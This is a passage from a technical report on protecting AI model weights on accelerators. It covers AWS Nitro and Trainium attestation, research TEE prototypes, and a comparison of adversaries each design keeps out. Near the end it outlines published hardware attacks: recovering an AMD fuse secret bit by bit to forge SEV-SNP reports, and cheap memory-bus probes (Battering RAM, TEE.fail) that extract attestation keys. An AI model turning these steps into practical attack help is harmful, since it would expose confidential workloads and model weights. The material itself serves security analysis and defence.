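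The system has two other parts. The Nitro Security Chip is the root of trust and protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes. The Nitro Hypervisor stays on the main processor, but it only allocates memory and processor cores and keeps instances apart. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a set of slides by an AWS vice president (Wilson, 2026), says the hypervisor has no shell, remote login or interactive debugging interface.

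Engineers who maintain a server can use only a limited set of administrative commands. AWS authenticates and logs each command, and says that none of the commands gives access to customer data.

AWS treats memory encryption as an extra defence against physical attacks. Its recent servers always encrypt the main processor's memory, but AWS mentions a separate key for each instance only where SEV-SNP is on. The hypervisor uses SR-IOV to connect the instance directly to the accelerator. The instance's threat model does not include the host, so Trainium presumably needs neither a bounce buffer nor TDISP, and the customer avoids the slowdown that NVIDIA's confidential mode can cause.

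### The contract and the outside review

AWS added the restrictions on operator access to its service terms in about 2023. A customer could therefore take legal action if AWS violated them, but would first have to discover the violation.

The same year, AWS hired NCC Group, the firm that later reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, to examine the Nitro System's architecture. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists seven claims that the reviewers affirmed:

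- No employee can log in to the host.
- No administrative command can access customer content on the host.
- No employee can access customer content on local storage or encrypted network disks.
- No employee can access encrypted data crossing the network.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs every use of these commands.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code directly.

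NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine these claims "as a matter of design", but a sound design can still have a faulty implementation. The review also predates Trainium2, and none of the seven claims mentions accelerators or the links between them.

### How a customer checks an instance

In 2025 AWS launched EC2 instance attestation, which lets a customer check what software an instance started with. It uses a specially built disk image, a signed document from the running instance, and a key service that compares the two.

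The customer first builds an "attestable" Amazon Machine Image (AMI), the disk image from which an instance starts. The build tool also produces reference measurements, which are hashes of the image's contents. To keep its own staff out, the customer can build an image that allows no logins, contains only the necessary software, uses read-only storage and has an internal firewall. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends these measures, as well as limiting operators to commands that are authorised and logged.

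When the instance starts, a virtual security device called NitroTPM records hashes in numbered registers. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that register 4 holds a hash of the first program the instance loads. In an attestable image, this program contains the hashes of the software it may load next and rejects anything else, so the hash in register 4 can cover the whole image. Register 12 holds a hash of the program's start-up options, so a customer can detect changes to them.

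The instance can request an attestation document containing these values, which the Nitro Hypervisor signs. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can act as both verifier and key broker. The customer writes a policy that allows KMS to decrypt data only for an instance whose document contains the expected values. Customers can use another key service instead, but it must still rely on AWS's root certificate.

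Every software update changes the hash in register 4, so the customer must also update the policy. A customer can avoid this by signing its images and having KMS check register 7, which identifies the accepted signing certificate. But an old image with a known flaw still passes until the customer replaces the certificate.

AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* tells outside verifiers to turn off checks against certificate revocation lists. Verifiers can still check a certificate's validity dates, but they cannot use a revocation list to learn that AWS has withdrawn it early. NVIDIA's verifier does check for revoked certificates.

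### Releasing a model's weights to Trainium2

Suppose the model company wants to run its 140 GB model on a Trn2 instance, an AWS server with Trainium2 chips. The company wants to prevent both AWS and its own administrators from accessing the weights.

1. The company builds an attestable image with the Trainium driver and its serving program, but no remote login. It keeps the reference measurements.
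2. It encrypts the weights with a data key, then has KMS encrypt the data key. The KMS policy allows decryption only if registers 4 and 12 match the reference measurements.
3. It launches the Trn2 instance from the image with NitroTPM enabled. The instance downloads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
4. The serving program creates a temporary pair of keys. It then uses a tool that AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes to obtain a signed document containing the public key.
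5. The program sends the document and the encrypted data key to KMS, which checks the signature and the registers.
6. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the program's public key. An eavesdropper, or another instance that copied the document, cannot use the reply.
7. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in the instance's memory and loads them into the Trainium chips.

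The model fits easily, because a Trn2 instance has 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*.

At step 6, KMS has checked the instance's software but has received no separate evidence from the chips that will hold the weights. AWS describes no Trainium counterpart to the H100's attestation report or encrypted PCIe transfers.

The company must also restrict who can edit the KMS policy. Otherwise, an administrator who cannot log in to the instance could loosen the policy and decrypt the data key elsewhere.

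### Which Trainium generations support it?

In July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed Trn2 and Trn2u, the version for larger linked systems called UltraServers, but not the first-generation Trn1 or the newer Trn3. This contradicts a speaker's claim in the 2025 talk that AWS supported attestation across all its instance types. AWS may have added Trn3 since July, so a customer should check before planning a confidential service on it.

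AWS promises customers of Trn1 and Trn3 that its staff cannot access their data, but without NitroTPM, those customers cannot use the Nitro System to prove to their own users which software is running.

Even on Trn2, AWS does not list the accelerator's firmware among what it measures. Registers 2 and 3 cover "extended or pluggable" code and data. On an ordinary computer, that means start-up code that plug-in cards supply for the main processor to run. Even if AWS uses these registers for Trainium, they would probably not cover the firmware running inside the chip.

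In the talk, AWS product manager William Yap said the AI chip is within the instance's protected boundary. This describes how AWS assigns the chip to an instance, but it does not give a remote customer a way to identify the chip or reject firmware with a known flaw.

Registers 0 and 1 describe the earliest start-up code, which AWS controls. AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update this code without breaking customers' policies. As a result, customers cannot detect changes to the code.

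### Can a Nitro Enclave use Trainium?

Nitro Enclaves, which AWS launched in 2020, protect data more strictly from a customer's own staff. An enclave takes some processor cores and memory from an instance and runs separately from it. Even the instance's root user cannot log in to the enclave. It has no network connection or permanent storage, and exchanges data with the instance through a single local channel.

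An enclave can receive only CPU cores and memory, so it cannot use Trainium. AWS has shown how to run a publicly available language model inside an enclave to answer medical questions, but the model runs only on the CPU.

Customers wanted accelerators, faster networks and more storage for AI. Yap explained that an enclave with all these features would look much like an ordinary instance, so AWS instead brought the enclave's attestation to ordinary instances. An enclave could still prepare prompts for a Trainium service, but anything it sends to the chip has to pass through the instance, whose software can read it.

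### Has AWS kept its 2024 promise?

AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* lists three principles for protecting AI workloads that AWS published in April 2024. The infrastructure operator must have no access to weights or data. Customers must be able to keep weights and data from their own staff. Communication between devices must be protected, with encryption on "all externally accessible links".

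AWS planned to offer an "end-to-end encrypted flow" on the upcoming Trainium2 and on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Customers would be able to load encrypted data into an accelerator after KMS had checked their application. AWS also said both chips offered secure communication between devices.

AWS delivered the first part in 2025, when NitroTPM attestation gave Trn2 customers the key release described above. "End-to-end" somewhat overstates the protection, however. The weights stay encrypted from their owner to the attested instance, and any protection after that depends on AWS's hardware.

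AWS has not clearly documented the second part, the encryption between devices. The table lists AWS's public claims for each place where weights or prompts could leak.

| Place | What AWS claims |
|---|---|
| Processor's main memory | Always encrypted on recent processors |
| Link from processor to Trainium | No specific claim of encryption |
| Trainium's high-bandwidth memory | No specific claim of encryption |
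| NeuronLink between Trainium2 chips | "Secure communications between devices", with no published details |
| Links between Trainium3 chips | No specific claim of encryption |

AWS does not appear to have named a cipher for NeuronLink, its scale-up link, or said who holds the keys. The phrase "externally accessible" is also ambiguous, since AWS could argue that it excludes wiring inside a closed server.

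Amazon's *AWS Graviton4 is the most powerful and energy-efficient AWS processor to date* (2023) says that Graviton4 encrypts all its high-speed hardware interfaces. But this claim covers only the processor's end of a link to Trainium.

These gaps matter more as the systems grow. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), a Trainium3 system can join up to 144 chips, with a combined 20.7 TB of memory, through a switch called NeuronSwitch-v1. AWS's controls may stop an administrator from remotely reading the traffic between chips, but only encrypting the links would protect that traffic from a technician with a probe.

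### What AWS announced at re:Invent 2026

AWS announced new hardware at its annual re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026 but, judging by the published coverage, no new encryption for Trainium. In *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, Dotson (2026) repeats the claim of zero operator access but otherwise writes mostly about speed.

Trainium3SR, now in limited preview, pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that has very fast built-in memory. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the second chip generates the answer. The two chips must exchange data about the conversation, so a confidential service would also have to protect the connection between them.

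AWS also introduced the seventh generation of its Nitro Cards, which carry up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous generation. Trainium4 servers should enter production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). The reported details of Trainium4 cover computing power, memory and energy use, but not confidential computing.

Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027 as well as rent it out through AWS. This may matter more for security, because AWS can promise that nobody will log in to its own servers but not to those in a buyer's data centre. Unless Amazon also supplied the Nitro System, the model company would need protection built into the hardware, like that announced for Google's TPU 8tx, and a way to verify it.

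### The Nitro Isolation Engine

In AWS's design, customers have to trust the hypervisor, so a bug in it could expose their data. AWS has responded by moving the most sensitive work into a smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and proving mathematically that parts of it are correct.

The Nitro Isolation Engine sits beneath the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each guest can reach (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor must go through the engine to change these tables and cannot read customers' memory directly. Intel's TDX module has a similar role, but Intel supplies it to cloud companies that run their own hypervisors, whereas AWS supplies both the engine and the hypervisor.

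AWS's engineers wrote the engine in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and checked the proofs with a program called Isabelle/HOL. The models and proofs had grown from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues described them at a 2026 conference. They establish several properties:

- **Correctness.** The verified operations do what their specification requires, always finish, and cause no memory errors or crashes.
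- **Confidentiality.** Suppose two runs of the system differ only in one guest's private data. An observer watching the system's actions cannot tell the runs apart, except through information that the specification allows the guest to release.
- **Integrity.** An operation on one virtual machine cannot change another's private data.

The proofs hold for every possible sequence of the operations they cover, whereas testing can check only some sequences. Chong and colleagues report that they have verified the main operations for managing virtual machines, along with power management, some utilities and part of the error handling. They have not yet verified PCI device management, which is the part of the engine most relevant to attaching an accelerator.

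The proofs also assume, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). A physical probe or a flaw in the processor could therefore defeat the protection even if the proofs are correct.

AWS has made the engine available on all Graviton5 instances but has not announced it for Trainium instances. For now, it is evidence of how AWS builds its newest hypervisor, but the model company cannot count on it to protect weights on a Trn2 server.

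### AWS as both operator and root of trust

Confidential computing normally divides trust between companies. When a customer rents an NVIDIA GPU from a cloud provider, the provider runs the server and NVIDIA's keys identify the chip. With Trainium, AWS designs the accelerator and the Nitro hardware, writes the hypervisor, signs the attestation document and operates the servers. It also runs KMS, which the customer may choose to use. A customer who distrusts AWS therefore still has to rely on AWS's own account of its systems.

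AWS's safeguards are strongest against a rogue employee. AWS has removed the usual tools for reading a customer's data, and its deployment rules are meant to stop any one engineer from installing a modified hypervisor. But AWS as a company could approve and sign a modified hypervisor, perhaps under a court order, much as Google could approve a modified server for Private AI Compute. The attestation document might look the same after the change, because the registers that AWS has documented cover the instance's software and not the hypervisor beneath it.

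Wilson writes in his slides that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust" and that engineers should justify that trust with evidence. He calls claims without assurance "veneer security". As evidence, he points to NCC Group's review, AWS's published design papers, its service terms and the Isolation Engine's proofs. He also quotes a long-standing critic of AWS who says the company takes security "deadly seriously".

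This is reasonable evidence that AWS means what it says, but it does not give the model company a way to check AWS independently. An outside key service would not solve this, because it would still rely on AWS's signature. AWS's SEV-SNP instances can provide evidence rooted in AMD's keys, but AWS does not appear to offer this for Trainium.

Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. If AWS extended the engine to Trainium, outside experts could check the code and proofs for hidden access or mistakes. A customer would still need evidence that its server was running the code the experts had inspected, and the attestation document, as AWS describes it, does not provide that evidence.

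## Can an accelerator be protected without TDISP?

Researchers have protected accelerators without TDISP, but only in prototypes. Some have built a complete TEE into the accelerator. Others check every program before an ordinary GPU runs it, or put a trusted device between the accelerator and the rest of the server. Methods that work on existing chips would be especially useful for GPUs like AMD's MI300X, which has no documented way to receive a model's weights confidentially. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* still described NVIDIA's as the only accelerator TEE becoming available on a large scale.

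### A TEE inside Graphcore's IPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the host. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes a design that works with an ordinary, untrusted host. The team, mostly from Microsoft, added a TEE to Graphcore's GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an AI chip.

Graphcore's IPU is easier to protect without TDISP than a GPU is, because Graphcore's compiler works out in advance what each of the chip's 1,472 cores will do, including every data transfer. A customer can therefore compile and encrypt the whole program on its own machine, and the host only has to store and forward the ciphertext. On a GPU, host software decides what the chip does next, so the customer has to trust that software.

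The root of trust is the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), a separate microcontroller on the IPU's circuit board. It generates its own secret the first time it starts, so even the manufacturer never learns it. Inside the IPU, encryption engines between the PCIe port and the cores run at the full speed of a PCIe 4 link. The added security circuits take up less than 1% of the chip.

Suppose the model company wants to train a model on a hospital's records, in a data centre that neither of them trusts:

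1. The company compiles and encrypts the training program, and the hospital encrypts its records. Both upload the ciphertext to the server.
2. The CCU switches the IPU into a trusted mode, which blocks the host from the chip's memory and configuration registers. It then erases the memory.
3. The CCU signs a report that covers the chip's configuration, the job and the parties taking part.
4. The company and the hospital check the report and send the CCU their keys, encrypted so that only the CCU can read them.
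5. The CCU loads the keys into the encryption engines, which decrypt the program and the records as the cores fetch them from host memory.
6. The IPU encrypts the trained model before writing it to host memory. When the job ends, the CCU erases the chip's memory and resets the chip to leave trusted mode.

The company and the hospital can go offline after step 4. The host could still try to replay or reorder the encrypted blocks, but the software on the chip checks each block's unique number.

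Vaswani and colleagues measured the slowdown from trusted mode by training image-recognition models on 60,000 small pictures. The largest model took 3% longer, 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089. The smallest took 58% longer, but about 96% of the extra time was spent setting up and closing the TEE, a delay that would hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks. In trusted mode, a single IPU was 13 to 17 times as fast as a 48-core SEV-SNP virtual machine.

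A public chatbot would be harder to run this way because each encryption engine holds only 16 keys at a time, enough for a small, fixed group of users. The proposed solution for serving many users is a trusted front-end server that decrypts requests and re-encrypts them with fewer keys. This would again require a processor TEE, but it could be on a different machine and would need only a small amount of trusted software.

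The prototype is also open to physical attack. Someone with access to the board could probe the wires between the CCU and the IPU, or the unencrypted links between IPUs. The researchers say a later chip could fix both problems with a built-in root of trust and encryption engines on the links.

The team had its first chips in 2020 but tested the design only on a development board that was not for sale. In 2023 it wrote that "significant work remains" before the design could become a product. Only a chip maker could adopt the design, because it needs new circuits.

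### Ascend-CC: new firmware for an existing chip

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) still calls the IPU design a proposal, and argues that it needs extensive hardware changes and doesn't support interactive use of modern AI software. The team, from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich, instead changed the firmware of an existing Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910A. The chip already has a root of trust and general-purpose cores that can encrypt and decrypt data. Like the IPU design, Ascend-CC doesn't need a TEE on the host.

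The model company and the user each agree on a secret key with the accelerator. The host copies the encrypted weights and prompt into the accelerator's memory and tells it to run the model. The firmware removes the host's access to that memory before decrypting the data. Afterwards it encrypts the answer, erases the prompt and lets the host collect the ciphertext.

Even with the memory closed off, a malicious host could add a task that copies some of the weights into the answer, because the host supplies the list of tasks that make up the model. The model company and the user therefore provide authentication codes for the programs and their order. If the list doesn't match the codes, the firmware does not decrypt the weights.

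With Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, Ascend-CC generally added less than 0.1% to the time to process a request. The researchers ran one request at a time and expect the overhead to rise slightly with larger batches. With a much smaller model and a 50-token prompt, Ascend-CC added 16%, because encryption took up a larger share of the total time.

The weights are readable in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory while the model runs, as they are on NVIDIA's H100. They are safe only if Huawei's firmware blocks every route to that memory. Huawei would have to release the new firmware, since the chip accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed. The paper describes a research prototype and does not announce a confidential mode for Huawei's products.

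### Honeycomb: checking programs on an AMD GPU

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) protects data on an unmodified AMD gaming GPU, the Radeon RX 6900 XT. Before each GPU program runs, the software tries to prove that the program can reach only the memory it is allowed to use.

In the paper's example, each of a program's 32,768 threads writes a four-byte number to the next position in memory. From the starting address and the number of threads, the checker can calculate the highest address the program could write to. If that address is inside the program's own region, every possible run is safe. The checker can't do this when a program reads an address from memory and then writes to it, so the developer has to add a check that the GPU performs during the run.

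In Honeycomb, the customer's application runs in an SEV-SNP guest. A small monitor beneath the guest's operating system lets the application start only programs that have passed the check, and only with arguments within the stated limits. AMD's driver runs in a separate virtual machine. A second monitor there inspects the driver's commands to the GPU and stops the driver from giving one customer's GPU memory to another, so the customer doesn't have to trust the driver. Honeycomb's trusted code is about 83,000 lines, compared with 1.5 million for the relevant parts of Linux and its AMD driver.

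The GPU also needs a key to decrypt the customer's data, a step missing from AMD's documents for the MI300X. Honeycomb runs a small trusted program on the GPU that gathers randomness from memory reads and the GPU's clock. The GPU and the guest use this randomness to agree on a key.

The language model BERT ran about 2% slower, and training a small GPT model showed no slowdown. The most affected of the 23 test applications, an image edge detector, took 27% longer. Encrypted transfers reached at most 2.2 gigabytes per second, compared with 10.6 without encryption, because a single processor core did the encryption. At the encrypted speed, loading the 140 GB model from the running example would take about a minute.

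The evidence is weakest for the connection between the monitors and the GPU. Honeycomb needs to send commands over a path that the host cannot tamper with. Mai and colleagues say their prototype uses SEV-TIO to provide this path. But their test server had EPYC 7443 processors, from the 7003 series, and AMD introduced SEV-TIO two generations later. The tests therefore don't establish that Honeycomb works over such a path. As an alternative to SEV-TIO, the researchers suggest letting the second monitor take control of the PCIe settings before any untrusted software starts, and using tamper detection against physical attacks.

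The second monitor also lacked protection during the tests, because the researchers had not yet enabled SEV-SNP for the driver's virtual machine. They had difficulty passing the GPU through to it. A customer can check both virtual machines, but the GPU provides no signed report. The researchers assume that the customer knows how the server's hardware is connected, including which slot holds the GPU. A customer in a rented data centre would have to take the operator's word for this.

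Honeycomb could be adopted without AMD's help, but it would take a lot of work. Its checker reads programs for AMD's RDNA 2 architecture, so someone would have to adapt it to the CDNA chips in the Instinct range. AMD has not published the correct start-up sequence for the RX 6900 XT, so the researchers recorded a normal start and studied the driver's source code. They found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers have since fixed. AI software would also need changes. The small GPT model required 1,529 statements about which arguments its programs may receive, though a script can write many of them.

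### ccAI: a guard on the PCIe connection

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves both the accelerator and its driver unchanged. It places a security controller between the server and the accelerator, and runs a small program called the Adaptor in a confidential virtual machine. The Adaptor encrypts the weights and prompts before they leave the virtual machine's private memory. The controller decrypts them and sends them to the accelerator over a short private PCIe link.

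This works with chips from different makers because they all use the same PCIe packet format. The controller reads each packet's header for its source, destination and request type.

| Packet | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Request from an unauthorised sender | Blocks it |
| Weights, prompts or results | Encrypts or decrypts them and checks for tampering |
| Commands and other non-secret data sent to the accelerator | Checks for tampering and dangerous settings |
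| Interrupts and routine status requests | Lets them through |

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an earlier design that used a similar controller to switch accelerators between secure and insecure use, but required special PCIe hardware and changes to applications.

Wang and colleagues built their controller on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. They tested it with three NVIDIA GPUs that have no confidential mode, and with accelerators from Tenstorrent and Enflame, but not with an AMD GPU. In the main tests, with a Llama 2 model on an NVIDIA A100, responses took 0.05% to 5.67% longer, and the delay before the first token rose by up to 6.13%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compressed to four bits per parameter, took 4.66% longer.

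These results depend heavily on optimisation. Without it, the Llama 2 model took roughly eight to ten times as long to respond, partly because the Adaptor and the controller exchanged too many small messages. The researchers also claim an advantage over the H100, citing studies in which the H100's confidential mode added more than 20% to response times. That comparison may be out of date, since Asad and Grunseid found only small throughput losses on well-configured Blackwell GPUs.

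The private link carries the weights unencrypted, so an attacker could bypass the encryption by putting a probe between the controller and the accelerator. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose sealing both in a case with pressure and temperature sensors, whose readings the customer can check remotely. They don't report any attempt to break into such a case. They also assume that the accelerator's firmware is free of malicious code.

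The controller has access only to PCIe traffic, so anyone who deploys ccAI would also have to close or guard the accelerator's debugging ports and any connection to the server's management controller.

Server makers or cloud operators could adopt ccAI without waiting for accelerator makers to add TDISP, and could use it to protect cards they already own. It is harder to fit in an MI300X server, where eight GPU modules share a circuit board, because the server's designer would probably have to change the board to make room for the controllers.

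Newer work covers other hardware. Wang, Leach and colleagues (2025) address accelerators for Arm's confidential virtual machines, and *WADJET* (2026) addresses how to authorise whole jobs on FPGA accelerators.

### Models that need several chips

All four teams tested their designs with one accelerator at a time. The 140 GB model would not fit on any of the chips they used.

| Design | Memory on the test chip | Chips needed to hold 140 GB | Protection for links between chips |
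|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore IPU | About 0.9 GB | About 156 | None in the prototype |
| Ascend-CC | 32 GB | 5 | Not described |
| Honeycomb | 16 GB | 9 | Not described |
| ccAI, with an NVIDIA A100 | 40 or 80 GB | 4 or 2 | Not described |

The IPU design would be the easiest to extend, because Graphcore's compiler already produces a separate program for each IPU. The only addition needed would be encryption engines on the links, which would require a new chip.

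Ascend-CC and Honeycomb encrypt data in software, which may be too slow for the scale-up links between chips. Those links can carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, while the general-purpose cores on the Ascend 910A can process at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, and Honeycomb's encrypted transfers are slower still. Chips that had to encrypt everything they exchanged in software would spend much of their time waiting for encryption.

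Each ccAI controller currently serves one accelerator. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version could serve several, with separate keys and rules for each. That would protect data that the accelerators exchange through the controller, but not data sent over a scale-up link such as NVLink or Infinity Fabric, which bypasses it. An operator could seal a whole group of accelerators and their links in one case, though this would be difficult for a system that fills a rack. Wang and colleagues also suggest adapting the controller to connections other than PCIe, but this would require a published packet format, which proprietary links may not have.

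## Whom must a user trust under each design?

Every accelerator on the market requires its user to trust someone. The designs differ in which adversaries they keep out and how much of that protection an outsider can confirm. The model company in the running example has six possible adversaries: an administrator acting without permission, an intruder who controls the hypervisor, another customer of the same cloud, someone with physical access to the server, the cloud company itself, and the chip maker.

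### Six adversaries compared

In the table, "shown" means outside researchers or reviewers examined a protection and it largely held up. "Design" in brackets means they reviewed the architecture rather than testing the chip. "Stated" means only the vendor vouches for the protection. "Not covered" means the vendor excludes the threat, or the design requires the user to trust that party. "Undocumented" means the vendor's public documents describe no such protection.

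The NVIDIA column is for a single H100 in confidential mode, the TPU column for Google's Private AI Compute, and the Trainium column for AWS's Trn2 servers.

| Adversary | NVIDIA | AMD MI300/MI350 | AMD MI455X | Intel Gaudi | Google TPU | AWS Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue administrator | Shown | Undocumented | Stated | Undocumented | Shown (design) | Shown (design) for the host, stated for the chip |
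| Compromised hypervisor | Shown | Undocumented | Stated, for secrecy only | Undocumented | Shown (design) | Not covered |
| Another tenant | Shown | Stated | Stated | Undocumented | Stated | Stated |
| Physical access | Stated for PCIe, not covered for host memory | Not covered | Stated in part | Not covered | Stated in part | Stated in part |
| Cloud company as a whole | Shown for software, not covered for physical access | Undocumented | Stated for software | Undocumented | Not covered | Not covered |
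| Chip maker | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A company that puts its model on an MI300, an MI350 or a Gaudi card has to trust the operator with everything it sends to the chip.

NVIDIA's column has the best evidence, most of it from tests by Gu and colleagues. The threat model they used includes an attacker who rewrites the GPU's firmware, moves the GPU from one guest to another or removes it from the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that confidential mode disables the JTAG debugging interface, which Intel does not discuss for Gaudi, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. Another tenant is a weaker adversary than the hypervisor, so a design that keeps out the hypervisor should also keep out other tenants.

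Data can still leak where protection is "shown". In 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published TDXRay, a method that lets a malicious host infer sensitive data by watching which parts of memory a TDX guest uses. Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the guest can prevent this by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known and outside what it promises SEV-SNP will stop. Both responses leave the customer's own programmers to hide the guest's pattern of memory use.

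The MI455X column is the most likely to change. AMD disclosed an integrity weakness at Hot Chips but otherwise claims most of the protections NVIDIA does. Outsiders have no published way to check AMD's claims.

### Keeping the operator out, or restraining it

The serious contenders fall into two groups in the row for the cloud company as a whole. NVIDIA's GPUs are in the first, as is the MI455X if AMD's claims hold. Their hardware keeps the operator out, and the customer can check evidence signed with the keys of a company that does not run the servers. In the second group, Google and AWS design the chip, run the cloud and limit what their own staff can do.

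*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes this as the difference between cryptographic and administrative controls. Background checks and access audits restrain employees, but the machine can still reveal the data unless its memory is encrypted. This contrast slightly understates AWS's protections, because AWS has removed the tools for reading customers' memory as well as forbidding it. However, AWS could restore those tools with a software update.

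*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, acknowledges that outsiders can find it hard to verify restrictions on operators. It cites the independent review of AWS's Nitro System as a way to address this problem. Unlike an attestation report, which describes the server about to receive the weights, such a review describes a system only as it was at the time of the review.

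There is still a good case for the second family. A dishonest or careless employee is probably a more common danger than a cloud company that deliberately harms its customers, and Google and AWS have built strong defences against such employees. Their customers also depend on fewer companies. Someone who rents an H100 attached to a TDX guest must trust Intel's firmware, NVIDIA's firmware and the cloud company's physical security. A serious flaw in either chip maker's work can expose the data. A Trainium customer depends mainly on AWS, which can fix most of its system without waiting for a supplier.

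The first family protects users better when the cloud company itself is the adversary, or when a court orders it to hand over a customer's data. AWS could comply by approving a modified hypervisor. A cloud company that rents out H100s in confidential mode can't get the data through software unless it finds a flaw or gets help from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, which may be in another country. However, it has physical access to its servers, which has weakened this protection more seriously since 2025.

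### Every design trusts a manufacturer

Defenders of Google's and AWS's approach can reply that NVIDIA's customers must also trust a company. Attestation cannot show whether NVIDIA has hidden something in its firmware, most of which outsiders cannot inspect. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs contain no backdoors, but customers cannot verify this, just as Trainium customers cannot verify AWS's promises.

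Asad and colleagues concede the general point about their own subject. SEV-SNP, they write, "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

That party can also make mistakes. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to forge attestation reports for AMD's EPYC 7003 series, the first with SEV-SNP. Each processor stores a secret number in fuses, which are on-chip links that can change permanently from 0 to 1. The processor makes its signing key by hashing the secret repeatedly, with more rounds for older firmware. Old firmware therefore cannot derive a newer version's key, and a verifier can tell which version signed a report.

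The attack begins with a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which AMD disclosed in 2021 and cannot rewrite. Through it, someone in control of the host can run their own program on the AMD Secure Processor. AMD had stopped such programs from reading the fuses that hold the secret, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin describe how an attacker can recover the secret one bit at a time:

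1. The program tries to set one fuse to 1.
2. The attacker restarts the server and looks at the new signing key.
3. If the key has changed, the bit was 0. If it has not, the bit was already 1.
4. The attacker repeats this for all 256 bits.

The attacker can use the original secret to sign a report listing any firmware version, including a fully updated one. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This does little to reassure a customer, because a forged report would list the updated firmware that is supposed to fix the flaw. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on the 7003 series, so the model company's simplest defence is to have its verifier reject those processors.

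Users must trust the chip's manufacturer under both kinds of design, but the designs differ in whether the manufacturer also runs the data centre. NVIDIA could plant a backdoor in its GPUs, but a separate cloud company runs the data centre and cannot sign NVIDIA's firmware. Stealing the weights through a backdoor would normally take both companies, or one company and a flaw in the other's work. With Trainium or Private AI Compute, the same company signs the firmware and runs the data centre.

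The chip maker also runs a greater risk of being caught than the operator. A backdoor in silicon is present in every customer's hardware, where any researcher might find it. A backdoor added through a firmware update changes the measurements, which a customer who accepts only specific values will notice. An operator, by contrast, can modify one customer's server for a few hours and then restore it.

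### Cheap attacks on the processor's memory

SEV-SNP and TDX encrypt what the processor writes to its memory modules. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) that get around this encryption using a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

Battering RAM works on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. The board behaves normally while the server starts. The attacker then flips a switch that makes the board redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replace it with an older copy. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack defeats both SEV-SNP and SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs. KU Leuven, a university whose researchers took part, says the board costs less than 50 euros. In response to an earlier attack, AMD's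 firmware now checks for misdirected addresses at start-up, but Battering RAM passes this check because it starts redirecting addresses only afterwards.

*TEE.fail* extends this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their probe for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. Attackers also need control of the host's operating system to steer the data they want to the one memory channel the probe can monitor.

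The probe can reveal a secret key without breaking the encryption, because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Software that signs a message often prepares a table of numbers, then looks up entries according to successive pieces of its secret key. The probe records the ciphertext of each entry as the software fills the table. When the software later fetches an entry, its ciphertext matches one of those recorded, which reveals that piece of the key.

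The researchers used this method to extract an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine during a single signing operation. The key let them sign false TDX reports on any computer. They then passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different machine as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while every check succeeded. If an attacker did this to the model company, the company's key broker would release the weights to an ordinary server. TDISP would probably not help, because the guest meant to inspect the GPU would be fake.

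Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP guest on AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors with ciphertext hiding switched on. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory, but it has no effect on a probe attached to the memory.

These results weaken every accelerator design that relies on SEV-SNP or TDX:

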